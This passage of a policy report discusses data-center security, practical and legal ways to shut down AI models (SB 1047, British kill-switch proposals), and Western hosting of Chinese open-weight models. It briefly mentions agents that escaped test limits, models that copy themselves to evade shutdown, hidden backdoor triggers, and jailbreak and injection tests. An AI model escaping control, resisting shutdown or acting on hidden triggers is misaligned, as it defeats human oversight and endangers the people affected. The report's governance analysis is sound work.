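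In a workable compromise, a technical body with members from several countries could write the standard, and the host state could make it binding. An auditor acceptable to both the developer and the host state would test the site. The developer would receive the full findings, while the regulator would learn only whether the site had passed and the operator's deadline for fixing any serious faults. The regulator might dislike seeing so little, but it could replace an auditor whose sites kept failing.

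The law could require operators that host closed frontier models to meet at least their share of SL3. Heim and colleagues expected large cloud companies to protect against opportunistic attackers. SL3 goes further and also covers insiders, who are a particular risk in a rented building. Experts disagree too much about SL4 and SL5 for a general law to require them. The minimum should depend on the model rather than the building's power capacity.

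### Is a contract enough?

Developers already have strong reasons to demand good security, and a contract has advantages over a law. It can be more specific, the parties can update it quickly, and the developer knows which of its models most need protecting. The EU AI Act already relies on such contracts for the physical security of the riskiest models.

But a developer doesn't count the public's losses when it decides what security to buy. Suppose, for illustration, that a measure costs $20 million a year and makes theft 2 percentage points less likely. If a theft would cost the developer $500 million, the measure saves it an average of 0.02 × $500 million = $10 million a year, so the developer will sensibly refuse to pay for it. If criminals would also use the stolen model to do $1 billion of harm to others, the measure saves the developer and the public a combined average of $30 million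 a year, which makes it worth buying. The gap between the developer's savings and the total savings will be largest for the models that could do the most damage.

Contracts and laws also differ in how they deal with breaches. An operator and a developer may both prefer to keep a theft quiet, but a law can require them to report it, as NIS2 might. A contract can make the operator pay damages, but a neocloud that has borrowed heavily to buy chips may not have the money, and damages would not recover the weights. A regulator can order an inspection before a breach happens.

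Security terms also depend on the developer's bargaining power. Anthropic can insist on terms with Amazon because Amazon wants to sell its models. A small developer trying to rent scarce chips may have to accept whatever security it is offered. If the cloud company leases its building, the developer has no direct claim against the landlord. In those cases, a legal minimum would make much more difference than it would at Amazon's Bedrock, particularly if it applied to each company for the part of the site it controls.

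## Being able to shut a model down

If a model is causing harm on the machines where its developer meant it to run, someone has to stop it. Good security can keep a thief from copying the model, but it doesn't prevent this kind of harm. If the developer is abroad and doesn't respond, the data center operator will probably have to shut the model down.

News reports often call the ability to shut a model down a "kill switch." Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that a company can turn off individual servers, but that AI has no actual red button because the strongest systems run across many computers. People use "shutdown" for four different acts.

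### Four ways to stop a model

To close an account, the operator cancels the customer's passwords and access keys. On a managed model service, this ends the customer's use of the model within minutes, while the model stays available to other customers. A cloud provider also has to stop any machines the customer left running, because their jobs continue after the passwords and keys are canceled. A colocation provider can end the lease, but the contract may give the tenant weeks to leave.

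Ending a workload stops one job and leaves the customer's other jobs running. A managed model service can do this easily because it started the job. A cloud provider first has to find which machines are running the model. Many clusters also run software that restarts failed jobs automatically, so the operator has to turn that off. The weights stay on the disks afterward. Training runs save their progress regularly, so a stopped run can resume from the last saved copy.

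Isolating a cluster means disconnecting it from outside networks while its machines keep running. This cuts off users' access to the model and the model's access to anyone else's systems. Isolation is usually the best choice when a model is breaking into other companies' systems, because it interrupts the attack and preserves the evidence in the machines' memory. It does not stop programs the model has already planted elsewhere.

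Cutting power is the bluntest method. Data centers have batteries and generators to keep them running when the grid fails, so the operator must disconnect those too. A sudden cut erases whatever was in memory, including evidence, and can damage other tenants' data.

The times in the table are rough estimates, measured from when the operator knows which customer or machines to act on. Finding that out may take much longer.

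| Act | Who can do it | Rough time | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing an account | Managed model service or cloud provider; a colocation provider can only end the lease | Minutes, or weeks for a lease | The customer's own users |
| Ending a workload | Managed model service; cloud provider, by stopping the machines | Minutes | Everyone who uses that job, which may include many customers of a shared model |
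| Isolating a cluster | Managed model service or cloud provider; a colocation provider only on lines it supplies | Minutes to an hour | Everyone whose machines share the network |
| Cutting power | Colocation provider, by rack, room or site; cloud provider, by machine | Seconds for a rack, longer for a site with generators | Every tenant on the same supply |

A developer at its own site can do all four, though it may need its landlord to cut the power to the whole building.

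### Capability and authority

An operator has the capability to shut down a model if it has the necessary equipment, records and trained staff. Authority is the legal right to decide that the model must stop. Operators usually get this authority from contracts that let them suspend customers who break the terms of service, while governments need a statute or a court order.

The ability to shut a model down and the legal authority to order a shutdown can exist separately. Amazon could stop serving an open-weight model on Bedrock today without any official asking it to. A Norwegian court might order Nscale to stop one particular model at Glomfjord, but if the tenant had rented bare machines, Nscale wouldn't know which ones to turn off.

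In 2025, Microsoft used its own authority as an operator to cut off some services to a customer. In August, *The Guardian*, working with two Israeli publications, reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft opened a review. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. He said Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. He also said the company had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's content.

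Microsoft cited its terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It kept providing the ministry with other services, including cybersecurity, so an operator can be fairly precise about which services it cuts off without inspecting content. But 50 days passed between the first report and the announcement, and an earlier review, published in May, had found no breach of the terms. *The Guardian* reported that the unit appeared to have moved the data, up to 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands within days of the August story. A model with 2 terabytes of weights would be one four-thousandth that size, so a customer who expects a shutdown would have little trouble moving it.

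Operators can act faster when they want to. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before suspending its hosting. Parler went offline and came back about five weeks later with another host.

### California's vetoed cluster duties

SB 1047, California's vetoed bill of 2024, would have made the capability a legal duty. It defined a computing cluster as a set of machines that can train AI, linked by a data center network of more than 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations a second. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, a cluster of that size has 100,000 chips:

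10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 10^5

The 2,304 B200s at Glomfjord would have reached about 5% of that threshold, counting operations on 16-bit numbers. The 100,000 chips that Tencent plans to rent through Oracle might have reached it if they shared one network.

The duties would have applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, generally one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The operator would have had to record the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would have had to keep records for seven years and show them to the state attorney general on request. It would also have needed to be able to promptly shut down all the resources the customer was using to train or run models.

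The last duty was sensibly drafted to cover everything under a customer's control, so a cloud provider could have complied without knowing which machine held which model. But a shutdown would have stopped the customer's harmless models along with the dangerous one.

Developers would also have had to be able to shut down their own covered models, but only the copies they controlled. For a foreign open-weight model, the cluster operator would therefore have been the only company required to be able to shut down a customer's copy, and only if the customer was renting frontier-scale computing. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. His objection applies to the shutdown duty too, since a fraudster running an already trained model on 100 chips would not have triggered it.

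SB 53, which California passed the following year, kept the 10^26 threshold, whistleblower protections, and plans for a public computing cluster. The legislature dropped the developer's duty to be able to shut down its own models, as well as all the duties on cluster operators. New York's RAISE Act doesn't include the cluster duties either.

### The British dispute

Britain has also debated whether ministers should have the authority to intervene. While the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was in the House of Commons, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed giving ministers "last-resort powers" over data centers and AI systems. The campaign group ControlAI and 11 other MPs supported the proposal, but the government did not endorse it, according to Computer Weekly. The Commons sent the bill to the House of Lords in June 2026 without the powers.

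The text, *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026), is still the most detailed version of the idea. A minister could order the shutdown of a data center, or of an AI system running in one, if there were reasonable grounds to believe three things:

1. Something had compromised the security or operation of computer systems the bill is meant to protect.
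2. An AI system in a data center had caused or contributed to this, whether or not it was acting autonomously.
3. The result posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

Operators would have had to install the equipment needed to obey such an order, keep a secure channel open to the minister, and hold regular emergency exercises. Before restarting, they would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. Failing to comply would have been a crime, and officials could have closed the premises or turned off the systems themselves.

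The amendment covered only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. It probably would not have covered a model that broke out of a developer's private test before release, much like the cases disclosed in 2026, or one that a foreign developer was still training on rented British machines.

Those escapes revived the idea of a shutdown power. On September 4, the Commons science committee asked the AI minister about the OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits, in a letter titled *AI safety and ARIA governance* (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had already proposed a similar power in the Lords, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. His proposal would have let the government shut down data centers as well as AI systems if national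 security were threatened. Kelly, citing the BBC, reports that he called it a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure.

The UK government rejected the proposal for an AI "kill switch" on September 11. In *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*, Lloyd (2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying the UK "cannot simply turn AI off." According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which also draws on the BBC, the main reason was that blocking dangerous models in Britain would do little if the same systems remained available or were built elsewhere.

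Some people who worry about AI agreed with the British parliament's decision to reject an AI off switch. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he understood the decision because one country's switch would be largely ineffective without the cooperation of AI providers and everyone else who runs the infrastructure (*Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence*, in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, 2026). The trade publication A-Team Insight makes a similar point about companies that use AI. A domestic order may stop one part of a service while the model, the backup or the software that controls the service sits in another country.

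Ministers were already looking at narrower powers. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that they were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. Government amendments in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would let a minister order an essential service to stop using or disable a supplier's product, even if the supplier was abroad. A minister could thus order a hospital to disconnect a foreign model, but the model would keep running for everyone else.

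*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government tabled a clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. Testing could give ministers better grounds for ordering a shutdown, but the power to test does not include the power to order one.

Clement-Jones's proposal had little chance in the Lords Grand Committee, which doesn't hold votes and so can't pass an amendment the government opposes. The government also has a comfortable majority in the Commons. In June, MPs rejected a much milder amendment calling for a published strategy on reliance on foreign technology by 255 votes to 77, according to the website of the MP Valerie Vaz. On December 7 the bill was due back in the Lords, and no shutdown power had become law.

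*Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models. This is a better argument against strict conditions on releasing models than against an emergency power. A developer might skip a market where every release needed approval, but it would have less reason to leave over a power that ministers might never use.

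### One model, three countries

Suppose a developer in a fourth country serves a model from data centers in Britain, Canada and Japan. Each site can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 600. The British operator then shuts the model off on the government's orders.

If the model is closed, the British machines stop answering, and any long task running on them stops partway. Routing software detects this within seconds or minutes and sends new requests abroad. Canada and Japan can each handle 400 more requests a second, 800 in all, so they can absorb the 600 from Britain. British users may notice only slightly slower answers.

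If the sites are busier, each handling 800 requests a second, closing the British site displaces 800 requests a second, and the other two have room for only 400. The other 400, a sixth of the worldwide total, go unanswered. In general, two sites can take over from the third only if all three are normally less than two-thirds busy.

Some British customers lose the service either way because their contracts or the law require their data to stay in the country. These customers are likely to include hospitals and public bodies, so a shutdown meant to protect essential services could disrupt them most, while an attacker could still use the Canadian site.

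A copy of the weights also remains on British disks. The order should specify whether the operator must delete it or keep it for investigators. Deleting it would reduce the risk of theft, but the developer would still have other copies.

Only the developer can withdraw a closed model from all three sites at once, and it can do so quickly. In June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act, a peer said in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* reports that the resulting shutdown of Claude Mythos and Fable cut off British users. If the developer refuses, the British government has to persuade Canada and Japan to order their operators to stop running the model.

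If the model is open-weight and three unrelated companies host it, a shutdown at the British host cuts off that host's customers. Because the companies share no routing software to move them, the customers have to open accounts with another host. This might take an hour for a customer running a simple chatbot and weeks for a bank that must approve each new supplier. A customer that had retrained the model may lose its version if the only copy is on the British machines.

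If one host shuts a model down, the other hosts and everyone who has downloaded the files can keep running it. The developer can't recall those copies. A determined user with machines ready could download another copy in about half an hour at 10 gigabits a second. Someone running a large fraud would lose more time because they would have to find hundreds or thousands of available chips. British officials could order every host in the country to stop, but they would first have to find them, which would be hard for the smallest ones.

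A training run is relatively easy to stop. If a developer is training a model on 10,000 linked chips in Britain, shutting down that cluster stops the run. The developer can resume only if it has a saved copy elsewhere and can rent a similar cluster, which could take months when chips are scarce. Isolating the cluster before announcing the shutdown order would keep the developer from copying out its latest progress.

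The British government's argument is therefore strong when the aim is to keep people from using a model, but weaker when the aim is to interrupt something already happening on British machines, such as a training run or an attack on the power grid. An attacker might restart elsewhere, though a few hours' delay could give the grid's engineers time to repair the weakness being exploited. Even this delay depends on shutting the model down quickly, because a model that had already copied itself to other companies' machines would survive the loss of its original site. Axios reports that researchers don't yet know whether humans could stop an AI system designed to evade them.

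### False alarms and essential services

The cost of a mistake depends on how much the operator shuts down. Suppose, for illustration, that a real emergency would cause £1 billion of harm and that a shutdown would prevent it half the time. The expected benefit is then £500 million multiplied by the probability that the alarm is real. If closing an entire site would cost its tenants £50 million, closing it is worthwhile only when that probability exceeds 10%:

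£50 million ÷ £500 million = 0.1

If ending one workload would work equally well and cost £500,000, doing so is worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%. A law should therefore let operators stop a single workload on weaker evidence, and require much stronger evidence before anyone cuts power to a building. Isolating a cluster for an hour while staff investigate can be a sensible middle course.

Operators can make it possible to shut down one system without disrupting others only if they prepare for it. A-Team Insight lists what they need, including an inventory of systems, a map of which services depend on which, and tested plans. Without these, according to the same source, authorities may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and disabling infrastructure that supports many unrelated services.

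Shutting down a model is most dangerous when a hospital, bank or power company relies on the model itself. A deliberate shutdown could disrupt payments as badly as the 2023 cooling failure in Singapore did. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider such disruption when preparing to shut down their own models. A similar rule could require operators to keep a list of customers that provide essential services and to warn them first when time allows.

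Those customers need to make their own preparations. Any backup should be a different model at a different site, because the whole data center could go offline or the fault could lie in the model. A hospital that uses AI to sort urgent scans should have such a backup, or enough staff to sort the scans by hand for a few days. Regulators of hospitals and banks are better placed to require these preparations than the data center's regulator, because they know which tasks can't be delayed.

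### Misuse, intruders and drills

A government with a shutdown power could use it against a service that embarrasses it, or to favor a domestic company over a foreign rival. Sobel's amendment had some protections. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. If officials stepped in to enforce the rules, the operator could have asked the High Court to cancel their requirements or order compensation. But the amendment did not expressly give the operator that right against the original shutdown order, and it set no expiry date for orders.

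An emergency order should lapse after a few days unless a judge extends it, and both the operator and the foreign developer should be able to challenge it. An operator that obeys a lawful order in good faith also needs protection from customers' breach-of-contract claims, or it may delay complying while its lawyers study the contracts.

If a ministry could turn off data centers remotely, a hacker who broke into its system could turn them all off at once. It would be safer for the ministry to send a signed order over a secure channel, and for two members of the operator's staff to confirm it by a separate route before acting. This adds a few minutes, which is short compared with the time needed to identify the right machines. The operator should also keep its shutdown controls on a network that no hosted model can reach.

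Regular drills would show whether an operator can actually shut a model down. A realistic drill would start with what a victim of an attack is likely to know, such as an internet address and a time, and measure how long the operator takes to find the customer and stop one test workload. Observers should check that other customers stay online and that no backup site restarts the workload automatically. If a landlord, a cloud company and a tenant each operate part of a site, all three should join the drill, since each may assume that another would answer an emergency call at night.

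How much to practice depends on the service. A colocation provider needs to know which racks belong to which tenant and have staff who can safely disconnect them. A managed model service should be able to withdraw one model from every region it controls and restore it without bringing back the fault. Staff should practice restoring the model too, because an operator that doubts it can restore a service will hesitate to shut it down.

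## Hosting Chinese open-weight models on Western clouds

When a Western cloud company runs a Chinese open-weight model, it may be the only company a regulator can ask to test the model, filter it or take responsibility for it. This matters more as the models improve, and the most capable open-weight models are now Chinese.

### Who hosts them, and who uses them

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. Microsoft added it to its Azure model catalog on January 29, and Amazon offered several ways to run it on January 30. Amazon added a fully managed version to its Bedrock service in March, followed by models from Alibaba's Qwen family in September and from Moonshot AI and MiniMax in December. By then Google was also selling managed versions of Chinese models.

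The best recent evidence about users comes from *Beijing's AI Playbook*. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the House committees on homeland security and on China, published it on November 20, 2026, after a seven-month investigation that examined Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

Airbnb uses customized Qwen models for customer support, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One answers about 80,000 messages a day from guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds that the models run on a service provider's machines in the United States. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one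 would take six months.

Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one. Chinese companies' sales figures are therefore a poor measure of how widely Americans use their models. Hosts that sell models as a managed service can count how much each one is used, so a regulator would learn more by asking them.

Chinese models processed more than half of the text that AI models handled worldwide in February 2026, according to a Chinese newspaper cited in the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. Nobody has published a comparable figure for Western clouds.

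The chairs made 12 recommendations. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several, including an American open-weight program, systematic testing of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. The chairs also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. None of the recommendations Smalley describes would require cloud companies to test the models they sell. CNAS, an American think tank, came closer in June, when its *Red Lines* (2026) urged the Commerce Department to set security-testing practices for cloud companies that deploy models from developers they have no reason to trust.

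### What hosts do before they list a model

When Microsoft listed R1 in January 2025, it said it had run automated tests of the model's behavior, asked people to try to provoke harmful answers, and carried out security reviews. Its content filter was on by default, though customers could opt out. Amazon left more to the customer. When it added R1 to Bedrock, it recommended that customers turn on its filters, check for biased answers and monitor the results.

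Microsoft said in March 2025 that it also scanned prominent models for malicious code, known security flaws and signs of tampering. Such scans can find a malicious program hidden in a model's files. They are much less likely to detect that a developer trained the model to misbehave only when a rare trigger appears in its input, because that training leaves nothing in the files that looks like a program.

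A host can also change a model before selling it. In April 2025 Microsoft released its own version of R1, which it had retrained to answer political questions that the original avoided and to give fewer harmful responses. Few customers have the staff to do this themselves.

The license affects what a host must do and whom it can ask for help. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT license, which allows almost any use and disclaims all warranties. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that some newer, stricter licenses require certain large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. This could improve safety, because the developer and the host could use that agreement to arrange to share test results or warnings.

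Microsoft's announcement gave no test scores or pass mark, so customers could not tell how badly a model would have to perform for Microsoft to refuse it. Still, customers who load the same model files onto rented machines get none of Microsoft's checks. They have to handle access controls, logs, monitoring and testing themselves, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*.

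| | Managed model service | Customer loads the weights on rented machines |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the model | Operator | Customer |
| Who checks the files | Operator | Customer, if anyone |
| Who controls the filters | Operator, though customers may be able to turn some off | Customer |
| Can the customer remove the model's built-in refusals? | Usually not, unless the operator lets customers retrain the model | Yes |
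| Who acts if a test finds a fault | Operator, for all its customers at once | Each customer, if it hears about the fault |

Some services fall between the two columns. Amazon lets customers upload their own versions of certain models to Bedrock. Amazon then runs the model, but the customer chose it and may have removed its refusals before uploading it.

### What government tests have found

Governments have tested several Chinese models more openly than the hosts have, focusing mostly on hacking. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* in July 2026. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, is a Beijing developer.

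One of CAISI's tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent security flaws in the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It scores points for each step, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, compared with 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI had switched off the American models' outer safeguards for this test to measure their maximum capability.

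In a separate test, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when the testers used a well-known jailbreak. But it never refused to help with ten tasks that involved building a working attack but stated no harmful purpose. A host that tested only the openly malicious requests would have greatly overestimated how reliably the model refuses to help with attacks.

CAISI also tried to hijack GLM-5.2 with instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of the 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. A year earlier, CAISI had found that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than those based on American models to follow malicious instructions, a result CNAS cites. Chinese models evidently differ widely, so a host can't judge one by its country of origin.

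CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which the best models achieved on about 20 of the 41 flaws. On a simulated company network of about 20 machines, K3 completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. The same attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The network had no defenders, so the result shows a danger mainly to small, poorly protected companies.

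Japan's AI Safety Institute found Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and improve the model's safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August. The extra time does not seem to have been enough. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so their figures deserve some caution.

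The newest and most worrying result is from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses and finds them about equal, a first for an open-weight model. Neither completed the hardest network. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. That is within the four-to-seven-month gap AISI estimated in July, so a host can use today's best closed models to predict the capabilities of the open-weight models it may have to decide about next spring.

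CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers. It warns that the same model may give different results on another company's cloud, especially in tests of safeguards. A host may compress the weights to save memory, change the system prompt or add a filter.

### Is the host a supplier?

A cloud host owes its customers more care if its role is like that of a shop choosing which heaters to sell than if it is like that of the shop's landlord. Which role is closer depends on whether the host chooses the models, whether customers rely on that choice, whether anyone else could take responsibility, and whether testing the models would help.

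A company that runs a managed service chooses which models to offer. Hugging Face lists more than two million models, and Amazon has picked a small number of them for Bedrock. A cloud company that only rents out machines doesn't choose which models its customers run, and the same is partly true of Amazon when customers upload their own models to Bedrock.

Customers differ in how much they rely on the host's testing. DoorDash evaluated Chinese models before deploying them, and a bank would probably do the same. A dentist's office that buys a chatbot through a reseller will not, and it may reasonably assume that a model on Microsoft's list has passed some kind of check. Microsoft encouraged that assumption by advertising its tests of R1, and it would be odd for a host to attract customers this way and then deny any duty to test.

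The developer of an open-weight model is often a poor alternative because it may be out of reach and has usually disclaimed all warranties. Z.ai is also on the US Entity List. Downloading its public files sends nothing to the company, but an American host that found a flaw might need a license before sending Z.ai technical help to fix it.

American courts have disagreed about a similar problem in Amazon's online store. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a laptop battery from a Hong Kong seller exploded and badly burned the customer, and the seller never appeared in court. A California appeals court held that Amazon could be liable for the defect because it had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped the order. A year later, the Supreme Court of Texas ruled for Amazon in a case about a Chinese seller's remote control, because Amazon had never owned the product.

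Amazon is more involved in selling R1 on Bedrock than it was in selling the battery, because there is no outside seller. Amazon makes the copy, runs it and keeps the payment. But the comparison supports only a narrow duty, since the battery failed in ordinary use, while a model that writes a fraudster's emails is doing what its user asked. A host could fairly be held responsible for selling an untested model without being held responsible for every crime a customer commits with one. In the EU, even this narrow duty would generally require a new law, because the AI Act normally treats the developer as the provider.

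Testing can show how well a model hacks and which requests it refuses, but it can't rule out a hidden trigger. The results are most useful to a managed service, because its customers can't easily alter the model. A good refusal score means little on rented machines, where the House chairs say someone can strip a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

The case for treating a managed service as a supplier is strong, but it is weak for a company that only rents out machines. The duty should cover the service as the host sells it, including its filters and settings. The host should have to repeat the tests after a significant change and publish a summary of the results. If a model is exceptionally good at hacking, the host could screen prompts for attacks and verify every user's identity, or decide not to list the model.

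Hosts need not each repeat work that is the same for all of them. Suppose a thorough test of a model's dangerous abilities costs $200,000 and 20 companies want to host the model. Separate tests would cost $4 million in total, while a single test by a public body such as CAISI would cost $200,000. Each host would then only have to check its files and test its own filters, which a small company could afford.

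### Would a testing duty drive customers away?

The main argument against the duty is that customers can avoid it by downloading the weights and running them on rented machines, or by using another host that does no testing. If many did so, fewer people would use a model behind a filter, and the duty would have made matters worse.

Leaving costs some customers much more than others. GLM-5, which Z.ai released in February 2026, has 744 billion weights, according to CNAS. At one byte each they fill 744 gigabytes. One machine with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of fast memory, so it can hold the whole model. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, that machine costs:

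8 × $3 × 730 hours = $17,520 a month

This is a small expense for a company with Airbnb's volume of messages, which may prefer its own machines anyway. A small business that sends a few thousand prompts a month might pay a managed service only a few dollars, so it has little reason to rent a whole machine and could more easily switch to another managed service. The cheapest service may be the Chinese developer's own, which would send the business's data to China. The House committees concluded that running the models in the United States greatly reduces that risk.

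Delay would probably lose hosts more customers than the cost of testing would, because customers want new models as soon as they appear. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model's release, and its GLM-5.3 assessment about three weeks after Z.ai had planned to publish the weights. But testing before the weights are released is possible when the developer offers early access through its own service. The American and British institutes published their first results on Kimi K3 on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish assessments within 72 hours of release.

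A law could keep most customers from switching hosts by requiring a delay only when a model might set a new capability record. A host could immediately list any model clearly weaker than one the government has already assessed, and finish its own checks within a few weeks. The rule should also cover every managed service that sells to customers in the country, including small hosts and those with machines abroad. Otherwise, Amazon would lose business to competitors that skip the checks.

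The duty would do little to stop determined criminals, who can run their own copies. It would mostly benefit honest customers, who would be less likely to deploy a model that an attacker can hijack, and people who might be harmed by casual misuse.

### Safety, security and trade

The debate over Chinese models mixes three concerns. A model may be dangerous because of what it can do for anyone who runs it. It may be a security risk because its maker, or a government that can pressure its maker, might have built in hidden behavior or might collect users' data. It may also be unwelcome because it takes business from domestic companies. One way to separate these concerns is to ask whether a rule would still make sense if a Norwegian company had published identical weights.

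A rule based on GLM-5.3's ability to build attacks passes this test, because an identical Norwegian model would help criminals just as much. The House chairs describe an attacker who broke into a series of South Korean banks and other financial institutions this fall, reportedly using a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Barring American contractors from using DeepSeek would not have stopped that attacker, who could have used any model with similar abilities.

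Rules about hidden behavior depend on who made the model, and they can be reasonable. If a model helps control a power grid, passing a test is not enough, because testers could miss the trigger for a hidden behavior. The grid operator has good reason to consider who trained the model and what that company's government could demand. The risk from data collection largely disappears when a Western host runs the model, so the security case against DeepSeek's own app is much stronger than the case against a copy of R1 on Amazon Bedrock.

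| Measure | What triggers it | Effect on misuse | Effect on risks from the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order restricting DeepSeek in federal civilian purchasing | The maker | None | Reduces them within those agencies |
| House chairs' proposed bar for federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure | The maker's country | None | Reduces them where sabotage would do most harm |
| House chairs' AI bill of materials | The presence of a model in a product | Helps find affected products after a fault | Shows where a model came from |
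| Testing duty for managed services | What the model can do | Limits it on those services | Finds some faults, but probably not hidden triggers |

Bans based on a model's maker are also hard to apply to retrained models. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, point out that it is unclear how the federal order on DeepSeek applies to retrained versions of its models, or to models that other companies trained on DeepSeek's outputs. For example, Microsoft, an American company, retrained DeepSeek's R1 to change its behavior, but most of what the model learned came from DeepSeek, and a hidden trigger could survive the retraining.

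The chairs compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion program to remove from American networks. They argue that models are harder to trace than equipment because people adapt and rename them. That argument supports the bill of materials. The comparison is weaker on dependence, because telecommunications equipment needs parts and updates from its maker, while downloaded weights keep working without the developer.

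Western clouds could still lose access to new versions. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to review its most advanced models before release and keep the most sensitive ones at home. Brand and Lambert report that a separate proposal from China's commerce ministry would require approval for sharing frontier models abroad, though open-source technology would be approved automatically. If new versions stopped coming, a company that relied on Chinese models would be left with aging copies and might need months to switch. This is a sound commercial reason to have alternatives ready, and the chairs' proposed American open-weight program could supply them. However, an American model would need the same tests as a Chinese model with equal hacking ability.

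Chinese state media see only a commercial motive for the House investigation. Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quotes Chinese industry experts who call the investigation politically driven and warn that it will raise costs for American companies. The Chinese government, which backs the newspaper, wants Chinese models to spread, so it too has an interest in that conclusion. The chairs' emphasis on price and market share partly supports the criticism, but the criticism doesn't rebut the test results from the US, UK and Japan.

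Extending the chairs' proposals into a ban on hosting any Chinese model would be hard to defend on safety grounds. It would remove the filters and records that managed services provide, while companies and criminals could still run the same models on rented machines. Hosts could also still sell an untested American or European model that was just as capable of hacking a bank.

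## When two governments claim authority over the same data center

An American cloud company that runs a Chinese model in Frankfurt must obey German and EU law as well as orders from the US government. Usually it can comply with all of them, but sometimes one government demands what another forbids, and the operator has to choose which law to break.

### Territory and nationality

International law gives governments two main grounds for claiming authority over a data center. Under the territorial principle, a state can regulate what happens on its territory and conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it can regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) calls a foreign operator a "jurisdictional hook" because its home government can use it to exert authority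 over a data center in another country.

A government can make rules for a data center abroad that it can't enforce on site. British police can't enter a Norwegian data center without Norway's permission, but Britain can fine a British operator or prosecute its directors at home. The operator's staff can often do what Britain wants without traveling. For example, an administrator in London can copy a customer record from a machine in Norway, or stop the machine, in a few minutes. An operator's home government therefore has more power over a cloud provider than over a colocation provider, whose main tools are locks and power switches inside the building.

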